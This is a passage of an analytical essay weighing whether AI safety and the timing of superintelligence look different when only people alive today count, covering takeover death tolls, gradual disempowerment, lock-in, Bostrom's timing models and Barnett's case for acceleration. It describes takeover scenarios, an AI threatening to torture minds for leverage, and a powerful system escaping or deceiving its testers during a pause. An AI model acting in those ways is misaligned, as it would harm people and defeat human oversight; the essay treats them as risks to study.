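Whether some people would survive matters much more to a donor who compares AI safety with malaria nets. The earlier figure of $1,250 per life saved was for spending $10 billion to remove one hundredth of a 10% risk that everyone dies. If the 10% is instead the risk of a takeover that some people would survive, each life saved costs more.

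| Share of people a takeover would kill | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 90% | 7.2 million | $1,400 |
| 50% | 4 million | $2,500 |
| 25% | 2 million | $5,000 |

GiveWell's charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. AI safety work saves a life for clearly less if an AI takeover would kill 90% of people, but for about the same if it would kill 25%.

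But a takeover could also harm the people it didn't kill. If it killed a quarter of people alive today and made the remaining years of everyone else half as good, the total loss would be equivalent to killing 62.5%. The cost of preventing the equivalent of one death would then fall to $2,000. But if the AI treated the survivors well and cured their diseases, some of them might be better off than before. The present-people argument therefore depends on what life under AI rule would be like as well as on how many people would die. A longtermist can mostly ignore both questions, because humanity loses control of its future either way.

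### Losing influence without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can bargain, strike or refuse orders.

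The process could begin with a company replacing its staff with AI because AI is cheaper. Its competitors do the same or go out of business. As wages shrink, the government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies and has less reason to please voters. AI systems also take over administration, policing and much of the media. AI companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier. Each decision may make sense to the person making it, and nobody has to design a hostile machine. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

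If such a catastrophe happened quickly, much of the harm would fall on people alive today. People now in mid-career might lose both their wages and their political influence. If the process took a century, or if governments paid everyone a generous income, people alive today might lose little, while their descendants inherited a society they could no longer change. A longtermist would consider the slow version nearly as bad as the fast one.

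### Rulers and values that never change

Dictatorships have always ended eventually, because dictators die, their successors disagree, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. Advanced AI could remove all these limits. An army of AI systems might never disobey, and medicine might keep a ruler alive indefinitely. Even after the ruler was gone, AI systems could keep enforcing the same constitution or ideology. MacAskill warned about this outcome, called lock-in, in 2022.

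Three years later MacAskill discussed how lock-in might happen in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He thought it was "quite a bit more likely than extinction" this century. One route he described was through institutions that AI enforces. Another was that defending a star system might turn out to be much easier than attacking it, so whoever settled a system first could keep it almost for ever, and an early division of space would become permanent. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen guessed that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

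A worldwide dictatorship would greatly harm people alive today. If eight billion people have 40 years left on average and the dictatorship makes those years half as good, they lose the equivalent of 160 billion years of life, half of what they would lose in an immediate extinction. But whether it lasts for a century or a million years makes almost no difference to them. How star systems are divided matters even less, since it would affect hardly anyone alive today.

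Bad values can also do lasting damage without a dictator. A rich democracy might give all its citizens long, comfortable lives but permanently deny protection to digital minds, meaning computer programs that have experiences. People alive today could approve of this and benefit from it.

### Futures with vast suffering

Some futures could be worse than extinction. If companies could copy digital minds as easily as other software, they might create trillions of them to do work and ignore whether the minds suffered. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Charlie Harrison compared this with how people treat livestock now. Settlers might take factory farming or wild animals to other planets, or an AI might threaten to torture large numbers of minds to win concessions from a rival.

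Nearly all the victims would be beings that don't exist yet, so someone who counts only living people would give them no weight. The main exception would be an AI that kept people alive to hurt them or use them as hostages, which Greenblatt mentions as an unlikely outcome worse than death.

People who reject the impersonal view can still care about suffering in the far future. Many think it is wrong to create miserable people, even though there is no duty to create happy ones. Michael St Jules made a related argument in the same thread. He sees no value in ensuring that future beings exist, so he thinks preventing extinction mainly helps the billions of people who would otherwise die. But if humanity survives, an astronomical number of beings may exist whose lives could go well or badly, and he would put their welfare first because there are so many.

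### MacAskill's case for better futures

In August 2025 MacAskill published a series of essays arguing that longtermists had paid too much attention to survival. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use a simple model:

expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

"Surviving" here means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, counts AI takeover as well as extinction among the futures worth roughly nothing, so a takeover that left everybody alive would still be a failure to survive. The second term, which MacAskill and Trammell call flourishing, is the average value of the futures in which we survive, as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach.

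In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill supposes that the chance of surviving this century is 80% but that a surviving civilisation achieves only 10% of what it could. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would add 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72, or 36 times as much. For small improvements the ratio is eight to one, because one more percentage point of survival adds 0.1 points of value and one more point of flourishing adds 0.8.

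These figures measure the size of each problem but not how easy it is to solve. MacAskill thinks flourishing is larger and more neglected but probably harder to improve, and he concludes only that the two deserve similar priority. The 10% also depends on a disputed view of value. In the symposium, MacAskill described a paradise on Earth with no war, complete scientific knowledge and freedom for everyone, lasting five billion years but never spreading beyond the solar system. He reckons we could reach about 10²² stars, so if value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, this paradise might achieve less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. MacAskill found that hard to accept, although he saw serious problems with the alternatives too. If value levels off as the population grows, a decent future may be close to the best one, and work on flourishing would then add much less.

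People alive today would have little to gain from going beyond such a paradise, and they might lose. MacAskill acknowledged that the best course for the long run could require sacrifices from people who are now alive or in power. Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser at the symposium, offered what he called a cynical and oversimplified view, that attempts to steer the far future are long-term power grabs by people with certain values. Someone who considers only the interests of people alive today has good reason to be wary of such attempts.

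### The Existential Choices debate

The Forum had debated the same choice in March 2025, before the essays came out. Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, thought members had somewhat moved away from the word "longtermism", partly for the reasons Alexander gave in 2022. He worried that if they discussed only extinction, they would overlook projects to improve the future. He asked whether the next available person or dollar would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by improving what happens if we survive. Forum users marked their answers on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

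Of the 84 commenters whose positions appeared beside their comments, 55 disagreed, favouring work on better futures, while 28 agreed and one was neutral. Opinions were not very firm, since 43 were no more than halfway from the centre to either end of the scale. These figures leave out people who voted without commenting, and the Forum's readers are far from typical of the public.

The voters interpreted the statement differently. Tremlett had defined "our" as intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include AI systems that outlived humanity. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted this definition, so he classed most work on AI risk as improving the future. William Kiely ignored it because he thought it changed the ordinary meaning of extinction, and he agreed with the statement. At the symposium, Fin Moorhouse, who later co-wrote two of the essays, put the chance of extinction this century,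 in Tremlett's sense, at much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of reaching a point of no return at 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, didn't think AI successors would matter morally, and gave about a 90% chance that AI would wipe out the biosphere unless governments stopped people from building superintelligence.

Supporters of work on extinction mostly argued that it was practical. A commenter called Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important but much harder. Tremlett was not convinced that anyone knew how to improve them. He said he would reject some visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago. He also thought more moral views would support preventing extinction than would support any plan to shape what follows. Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while later generations can undo changes to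 values and institutions unless something locks those changes in.

On the other side, several people doubted that survival would be good, given how humans treat animals. Derek Shiller argued that most people already have reasons to fear extinction, while few are working out how to reach a worthwhile future. MacAskill similarly expects people to act on their willingness to pay for their own safety as the dangers become clearer, but he sees almost no demand for the best use of distant galaxies. He also said he had been wrong, years earlier, to doubt that anyone could usefully work on AI takeover.

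If MacAskill is right, persuading governments with the present-people argument gives longtermists a reason to work on something else. The more governments spend on survival for their own citizens' sake, the less an extra dollar from longtermists adds to that work. Governments don't yet spend on the scale Shulman and Thornley proposed, so longtermists still have good reason to fund survival.

jackva, a Forum user, thought the whole debate might do more harm than good. Few projects help clearly with only one of the two aims, and arguing in public about whether to prevent extinction makes the movement look out of touch. The first objection is fair for most AI safety research, since preventing a takeover serves both aims. It is weaker for the projects that MacAskill had in mind. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* gives the example of ensuring that future people have the correct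 moral views about digital beings, which would hardly affect whether humanity survives.

### Which research each side would fund

The table applies the two ways of counting to particular kinds of work. The middle column includes both deaths and other harm among people alive today.

| Research area | Counting only people now living | Longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing an AI takeover | Fund | Fund |
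| Making takeover attempts less deadly | Fund | Low priority, unless extinction is likely |
| Preventing an AI-backed dictatorship | Fund | Fund, and spend more |
| Keeping people's economic and political influence | Fund if the loss could come within decades | Fund |
| Welfare of future digital minds | Drop | Fund |
| Rules for settling other star systems | Drop | Fund |
| Making a hostile AI's use of the universe less bad | Drop | Consider |

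Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover. Defences against engineered pandemics might save billions of people alive today, but they would matter little to a longtermist if AI systems still took power a few years later. Conversely, MacAskill mentions work to ensure that a misaligned AI produces a somewhat better future even if it kills us all, which wouldn't help the people it killed.

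The two sides would also value a slightly kind AI very differently. According to Greenblatt, an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people could save all eight billion of us from its industrial expansion. Someone who counts only living people should therefore value research that makes such kindness more likely very highly. A longtermist would see much less benefit in it, because the AI would still control practically all of the future's resources.

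Research on digital minds is harder to classify, because some AI systems might already have experiences. If they do, they belong among those alive today, and someone who counts only present beings would have to decide whether to include them. Research on rules for distant star systems is easier to classify, because funding it requires caring about people who don't yet exist.

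## When counting only living people favours building superintelligence sooner

Someone who counts only living people has reason to hurry as well as to be careful. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and superintelligence might be able to cure both. If it could, each year of delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this means for people who already exist, a complication he had mentioned only briefly in "Astronomical Waste". He gives no weight to anyone born later, and he leaves out aliens, simulations and other exotic possibilities.

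Critics of AI development have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of her condition. The operation may kill her at once, but she may also die while waiting for a better surgeon.

### Now or never

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, where about 0.07% of people that age die each year. At that rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Writing x for the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

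(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Life extension makes the limit so high. If success added only 20 years, (1 − x) × 60 would have to exceed 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. If it added no years and made life no better, no risk would be worth taking. But compared with never building superintelligence, a 10% chance of killing everyone would be worth taking if success added more than about 4.4 years to the average life.

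The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment and that nothing worse than death can happen. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* questioned both assumptions. If only 3,000 billionaires got 1,400 years each, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Another commenter feared that AI might obey a few powerful people who then mistreated everyone else for ever. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to just under 49%.

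Never building superintelligence is also a weak point of comparison, because most people who want a delay don't want it to last for ever. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book calls for a worldwide ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying during the wait. If people have 40 years left on average, a steady death rate would be 2.5% a year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that people value every year of life equally, however far off.

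When the risk is P, a further year of safety work lowers it by about 0.105 × P. (The 0.105 is the continuous rate that produces a 10% fall over a year.) The people who live through the extra year also gain that year, worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or 0.0007. Against this, 2.5% of people die, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − P of getting the prize. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss:

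0.105 × P + 0.0007 = 0.025 × (1 − P)

This gives P = 18.6%. The risk falls from 50% to 18.6% in ln(0.5 ÷ 0.186) ÷ 0.105 = 9.4 years, which matches Bostrom's table.

He left the impersonal view for later work, but a simple version needs only small changes. Imagine a planner who wants to maximise the chance that humanity survives and doesn't mind which people are alive to benefit. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Ordinary deaths no longer count as a cost of waiting, and the extra year of life no longer counts as a gain, so the planner waits until

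0.105 × P = 0.001 × (1 − P)

This gives P = 0.94%, which takes about 38 years to reach.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people alive today | Humanity's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.4 years (best for people alive today) | 18.6% | 910 years | 81% |
| After 38 years (best for humanity's survival) | 0.9% | 565 years | 95% |

In this model, people alive today would rather launch immediately, at even odds of death, than wait 38 years, because about 61% of them would be dead by then. The planner would see launching after nine years as giving up roughly a one-in-seven chance that humanity survives. The two sides agree on every fact about AI but want launch dates almost three decades apart. With Ord's 10% as the starting risk, people alive today would gain nothing by waiting unless safety work cut the risk by more than about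 20% a year. The planner would still wait 22 years if safety work cut it by the original 10% a year.

Safety progress affects the wait in an unexpected way. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, people alive today should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years, by which time most of the danger is gone. Rates in between produce the longest waits. (One cell of the table has a misprint, which a commenter found by recalculating it. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

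The assumed death rate makes these waits too short. A rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 0.8% of the population a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer of them would die in the first years of a delay than a 2.5% rate implies. A death rate of 1% is closer to what this group will face over the next decade or two. With that figure, the same formula gives a wait of 17 years and a risk at launch of 8%.

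### What lengthens or shortens the wait

People may care less about a year of life the further off it is. If they discount future years by 3% annually, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years without it are worth about 18. The limit in the now-or-never model then drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting makes less difference to the best launch date when safety improves at a reasonable rate, as the worked case shows.

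| Assumptions (risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after success | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with each extra year of life worth less than the last | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good after success | 4.1 years | 32% |

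The prospect of a better life after success is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people in this case would wait about three and a half years, because they can't enjoy it if the launch kills them. They are more cautious if they value each extra year of life less than the one before. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once.

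The interests of the old and the young also conflict, which averages hide. Under the same assumptions about risk and with no discounting, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a launch within about four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone with 60 years left should wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Moral views that give priority to the worst off tend to favour an earlier launch, because old and sick people have less time to wait and poor or miserable people have less to lose. This argument is weaker if the poor would be the last to get the new medicine.

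Bostrom considers one view of fairness that would favour waiting. On this view, a life is complete at about seventy, so someone who dies at 30 loses far more than someone who dies at 90. This would give priority to the young, who do better with a later launch of superintelligence. He replies that extra years at 80 seem worth little because people are so often ill and lonely at that age, which superintelligence might change. Even now, many old people disagree with this view. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

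A commenter worried that the launch would never come, since each new year's population would also have 40 years left and choose to wait. That doesn't happen in the model as long as safety improves, because the remaining wait shrinks as the risk falls. Bostrom is more concerned about a political version of the problem. If leaders are always healthy and have decades ahead of them, each new group may postpone the launch for its own benefit.

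### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then test the real system instead of only weaker ones, and can use it to help with their research. He expects progress to slow as they run out of easy improvements. In one illustration, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

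If AGI is available now and the risk is 1%, the best choice on this schedule is not to pause. At 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months. At 20% or 50%, it is 1.3 years, exactly as long as the fast progress lasts. At 80% or more, it is 6.3 years.

People could also try to develop AGI sooner. Suppose it would normally arrive in five years, the risk is 50% today, and safety work would lower it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan in the model is to get AGI immediately, if that is possible, and pause for 1.3 years before deploying it, which is still 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise arrive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 95%, there is no reason to speed up.

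The advice to hurry depends heavily on the assumption that the best safety work can only be done once the system is finished. Bostrom chose the rates of safety progress for illustration, and nobody has measured them. If a powerful system could escape or deceive its testers during the pause after it is built, the supposedly most productive period for safety work would also be among the most dangerous.

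In November 2026 Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A 1.3-year pause is five to eight times longer. At Bostrom's fastest rate of safety progress, waiting 60 to 90 days would remove about 18% to 26% of the risk. At a rate of 10% a year, the same wait would remove about 2% or 3%. The comparison is inexact because Amodei's wait could happen several times during development, while Bostrom's pause happens once, before large-scale deployment. But if the risk just before that deployment is 20% or more, even a calculation that ignores future generations supports a longer final pause than Amodei's.

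Bostrom also models safety tests, which let people launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In the illustration above, someone who starts out thinking the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 99% would launch after 3.9 years without tests and after 5.05 years on average with them. Tests would lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the slower five-year period is 10% a year instead of 5%, tests make the average launch about two years earlier and slightly raise the risk. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

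Real pauses could go wrong in ways the model leaves out. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or push development into military programmes and less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. One commenter replied that several of these points describe pauses that fail, and don't show that going faster is safer.

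Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using up its own lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He says any lead is currently a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need agreement between companies or governments, and he worries more about pauses of that kind. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

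### What people alive today want

Jan Kulveit, who had written about gradual disempowerment, objected in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want more than healthy years of life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole of morality, but that it might be one part of a sound view and was worth studying separately. He agreed that concern for grandchildren is a reason to wait, but said that concern for parents and grandparents is a reason to hurry, and thought the two might roughly cancel out.

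A wish for humanity to continue has no such counterpart. Bostrom said it belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside, but this isn't fully convincing, because the people who have the wish are alive now. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom had posted the paper, made this point at length. He was confident that almost any politician would be horrified to hear that everyone was about to become infertile, even if everyone alive would live out a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave debts for later generations to pay. That shows that politicians give future people less weight than present ones, but not that they would be indifferent to the end of humanity.

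Even a little concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for their sake. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people do best to wait eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 years of life. Those who accept the sacrifice wait 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%, and still expect to live for 1,008. If the risk starts at 50%, the same sacrifice extends the wait from nine years to nearly 20.

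Habryka also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. By that logic, a generation with 40 years left to live should have accepted a 97% chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. If any generation had taken that gamble and lost, nobody alive today would exist. A consistent defender of the person-affecting view can accept this conclusion, but someone who finds it absurd already gives some weight to people who don't yet exist.

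### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter used this to construct a troubling case in which someone could kill 97% of people now and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years, above the baseline of 40, so the now-or-never calculation favours the killing.

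The commenter thought most people would find this massacre horrible, but argued that it is still better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could rebuild. On this argument, anyone who gives future generations even a little weight should prefer the massacre to the gamble.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the possibility that each extra year is worth less than the one before. He also thought that killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. Choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone an equal chance but very unequal outcomes, and some people also care about equal outcomes.

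It is reasonable to distinguish killing people from exposing them to a risk, though the distinction weakens as the risk approaches certainty. Appealing to equality is less helpful, because here it means preferring a 97% chance that nobody survives to a guarantee that 3% of people do. As the commenter noted, the objection also applies to the later models. Launching at a risk of 18.6% has the same expected death toll as killing nearly a fifth of everyone alive at the time.

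### Consent and policy

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström writes that Bostrom has been a major influence on his thinking about AI and that the paper shocked him. He calls the passage that limits the analysis to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom tell anyone alarmed by the conclusions that they follow from a view he was only exploring. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may not arrive.

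Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also doubts that the models reflect what people want. If you asked an average person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a good chance of living to 1,000, he expects they would think you were crazy. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about their own interests. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people longer lives.

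Häggström's most serious complaint is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Häggström thinks it is too much to require everyone on Earth to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a surgical patient still makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can help whoever decides. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of people who would have refused, unlike a patient who risks only her own life by choosing surgery, and Bostrom's models include no step at which anyone can refuse.

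Kulveit expected people to quote the paper informally as support for going faster, whatever caveats it contained. Bostrom called this plausible. He said the same was true of much of his work, and that he had no particular talent for staying on message. He does write that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but other sentences are much less careful. In the working paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the version posted on LessWrong it only "becomes plausible". In both versions, he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this depends on leaving out future generations.

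Häggström was particularly afraid that the paper would encourage Amodei to go faster. By September 2026 Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett goes further than Bostrom and openly supports faster AI development. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) bases the case on what AI could do for billions of people alive today, including better medicine and greater prosperity. He still thinks it is clearly worthwhile to wait one year to lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not to wait ten years to lower it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime.

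At current death rates, the toll over ten years would be closer to 620 million, but Barnett's conclusion still follows. One percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million expected deaths, so the ten-year delay would lead to almost eight times as many deaths as it prevented. To break even, a delay would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points per year. These figures assume that AI would save everyone who would otherwise die. Charlie Guthmann, who commented on the post, pointed out that new drugs take years to test and approve, and that Barnett can't call the distant harms unpredictable while treating the benefits as guaranteed.

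People had already argued in 2025 about a similar exchange rate between delay and extinction risk. Some proposed slowing AI down only if each year of delay would lower the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Habryka objected that people who followed such a rule consistently would probably cause human extinction within a century, since a 1% risk every year adds up to 63% over 100 years. Someone replied that people need to take the gamble only once, because they wouldn't face the same choice again once they had long lives and safe AI.

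The person who replied also thought this rule could justify waiting about ten years to build AI far beyond human ability, if people could safely use weaker systems in the meantime. They thought there was around a 7% chance that the world would be even that careful. So someone can count only living people, want the benefits of superintelligence, and still think companies are moving much too fast. Habryka conceded that someone who didn't care about future generations should prioritise making the current one immortal, and that AGI was probably the best way to do it.

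### AI successors

Barnett also has a reply to longtermists. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life might leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but AI systems that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and he expects that they would probably build their own civilisation and spread into space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but the long future would still happen, with different inhabitants. If so, the choice is between eight billion lives that AI might end and billions that it might save, and longtermists can no longer settle it by pointing to the enormous number of future lives.

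This argument works only if a future run by AI would be about as good as one run by people. Some longtermists fear that AI successors would not be conscious, so their activity across the galaxies would benefit nobody. Barnett replies that there is no good reason to think only biological brains can produce morally valuable experiences. But conscious minds can still live badly, and MacAskill counts an AI takeover among the futures worth roughly nothing.

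David Denkenberger, another commenter, argued that the two futures would have to be almost exactly equal in value, because even a tiny difference adds up to an enormous one over the whole future. Barnett answered that if humans will eventually lose control anyway, preventing a takeover now delays that by only a short time on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger replied that the eventual loss of control would have to be certain. If there were even a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent human control, and 10²³ lives depended on it, the expected stakes would be 10¹⁴ lives, more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today.

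The arithmetic favours Denkenberger, so Barnett's argument is stronger when he rejects such calculations altogether. Much like Barak, he says nobody can predict effects so far ahead, in his case over billions of years. That is hard to reconcile with his confidence that AI systems would go on to colonise space. Toby Tremlett described one way they might not. A pathogen made with AI's help could kill everyone while AI still depended on people to run its power stations, so no AI would survive to succeed humanity.

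If AI kills everyone now alive, the quality of the civilisation that replaces them does not matter to someone who counts only those people. For such a person, Barnett's case depends on two factual claims: that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would do little to make it safer. He argues that cars, planes and anaesthesia became safe through wide use, as people found problems and fixed them, and that AI models have improved in the same way. A commenter called titotal replied that people adapt more easily to a technology when it changes gradually, which is a reason not to speed it up. Learning from accidents also requires people to be alive to investigate them, as they are after a plane crash but would not be after human extinction.

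### How far MacAskill's prediction came true

In 2022 MacAskill predicted that some people persuaded to care about AI without longtermism would become accelerationists. Barnett's reasoning is close to what MacAskill described, since Barnett thinks the risk is small compared with what AI could do for people alive today. Bostrom's paper shows that someone who thinks the risk is large can reach a similar conclusion. But neither of them seems to have come to his view in the way MacAskill predicted. Bostrom helped to create the longtermist argument, and Barnett was writing to reject it and did not say that an appeal to his own survival had won him over. Nobody appears to have counted how many newcomers who heard the argument without longtermism later came to favour faster AI development.

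Nanda, who proposed the short version with a risk of 10–20% in mind, later signed the employees' letter on pacing AI development. If safety improves by 10% a year, the death rate is 2.5% a year and there is no discounting, Bostrom's formula gives no wait for a 10% risk and an eight-month wait for a 20% risk. If the death rate is 1% a year, the waits are about two years for a 10% risk and nearly nine years for a 20% risk.
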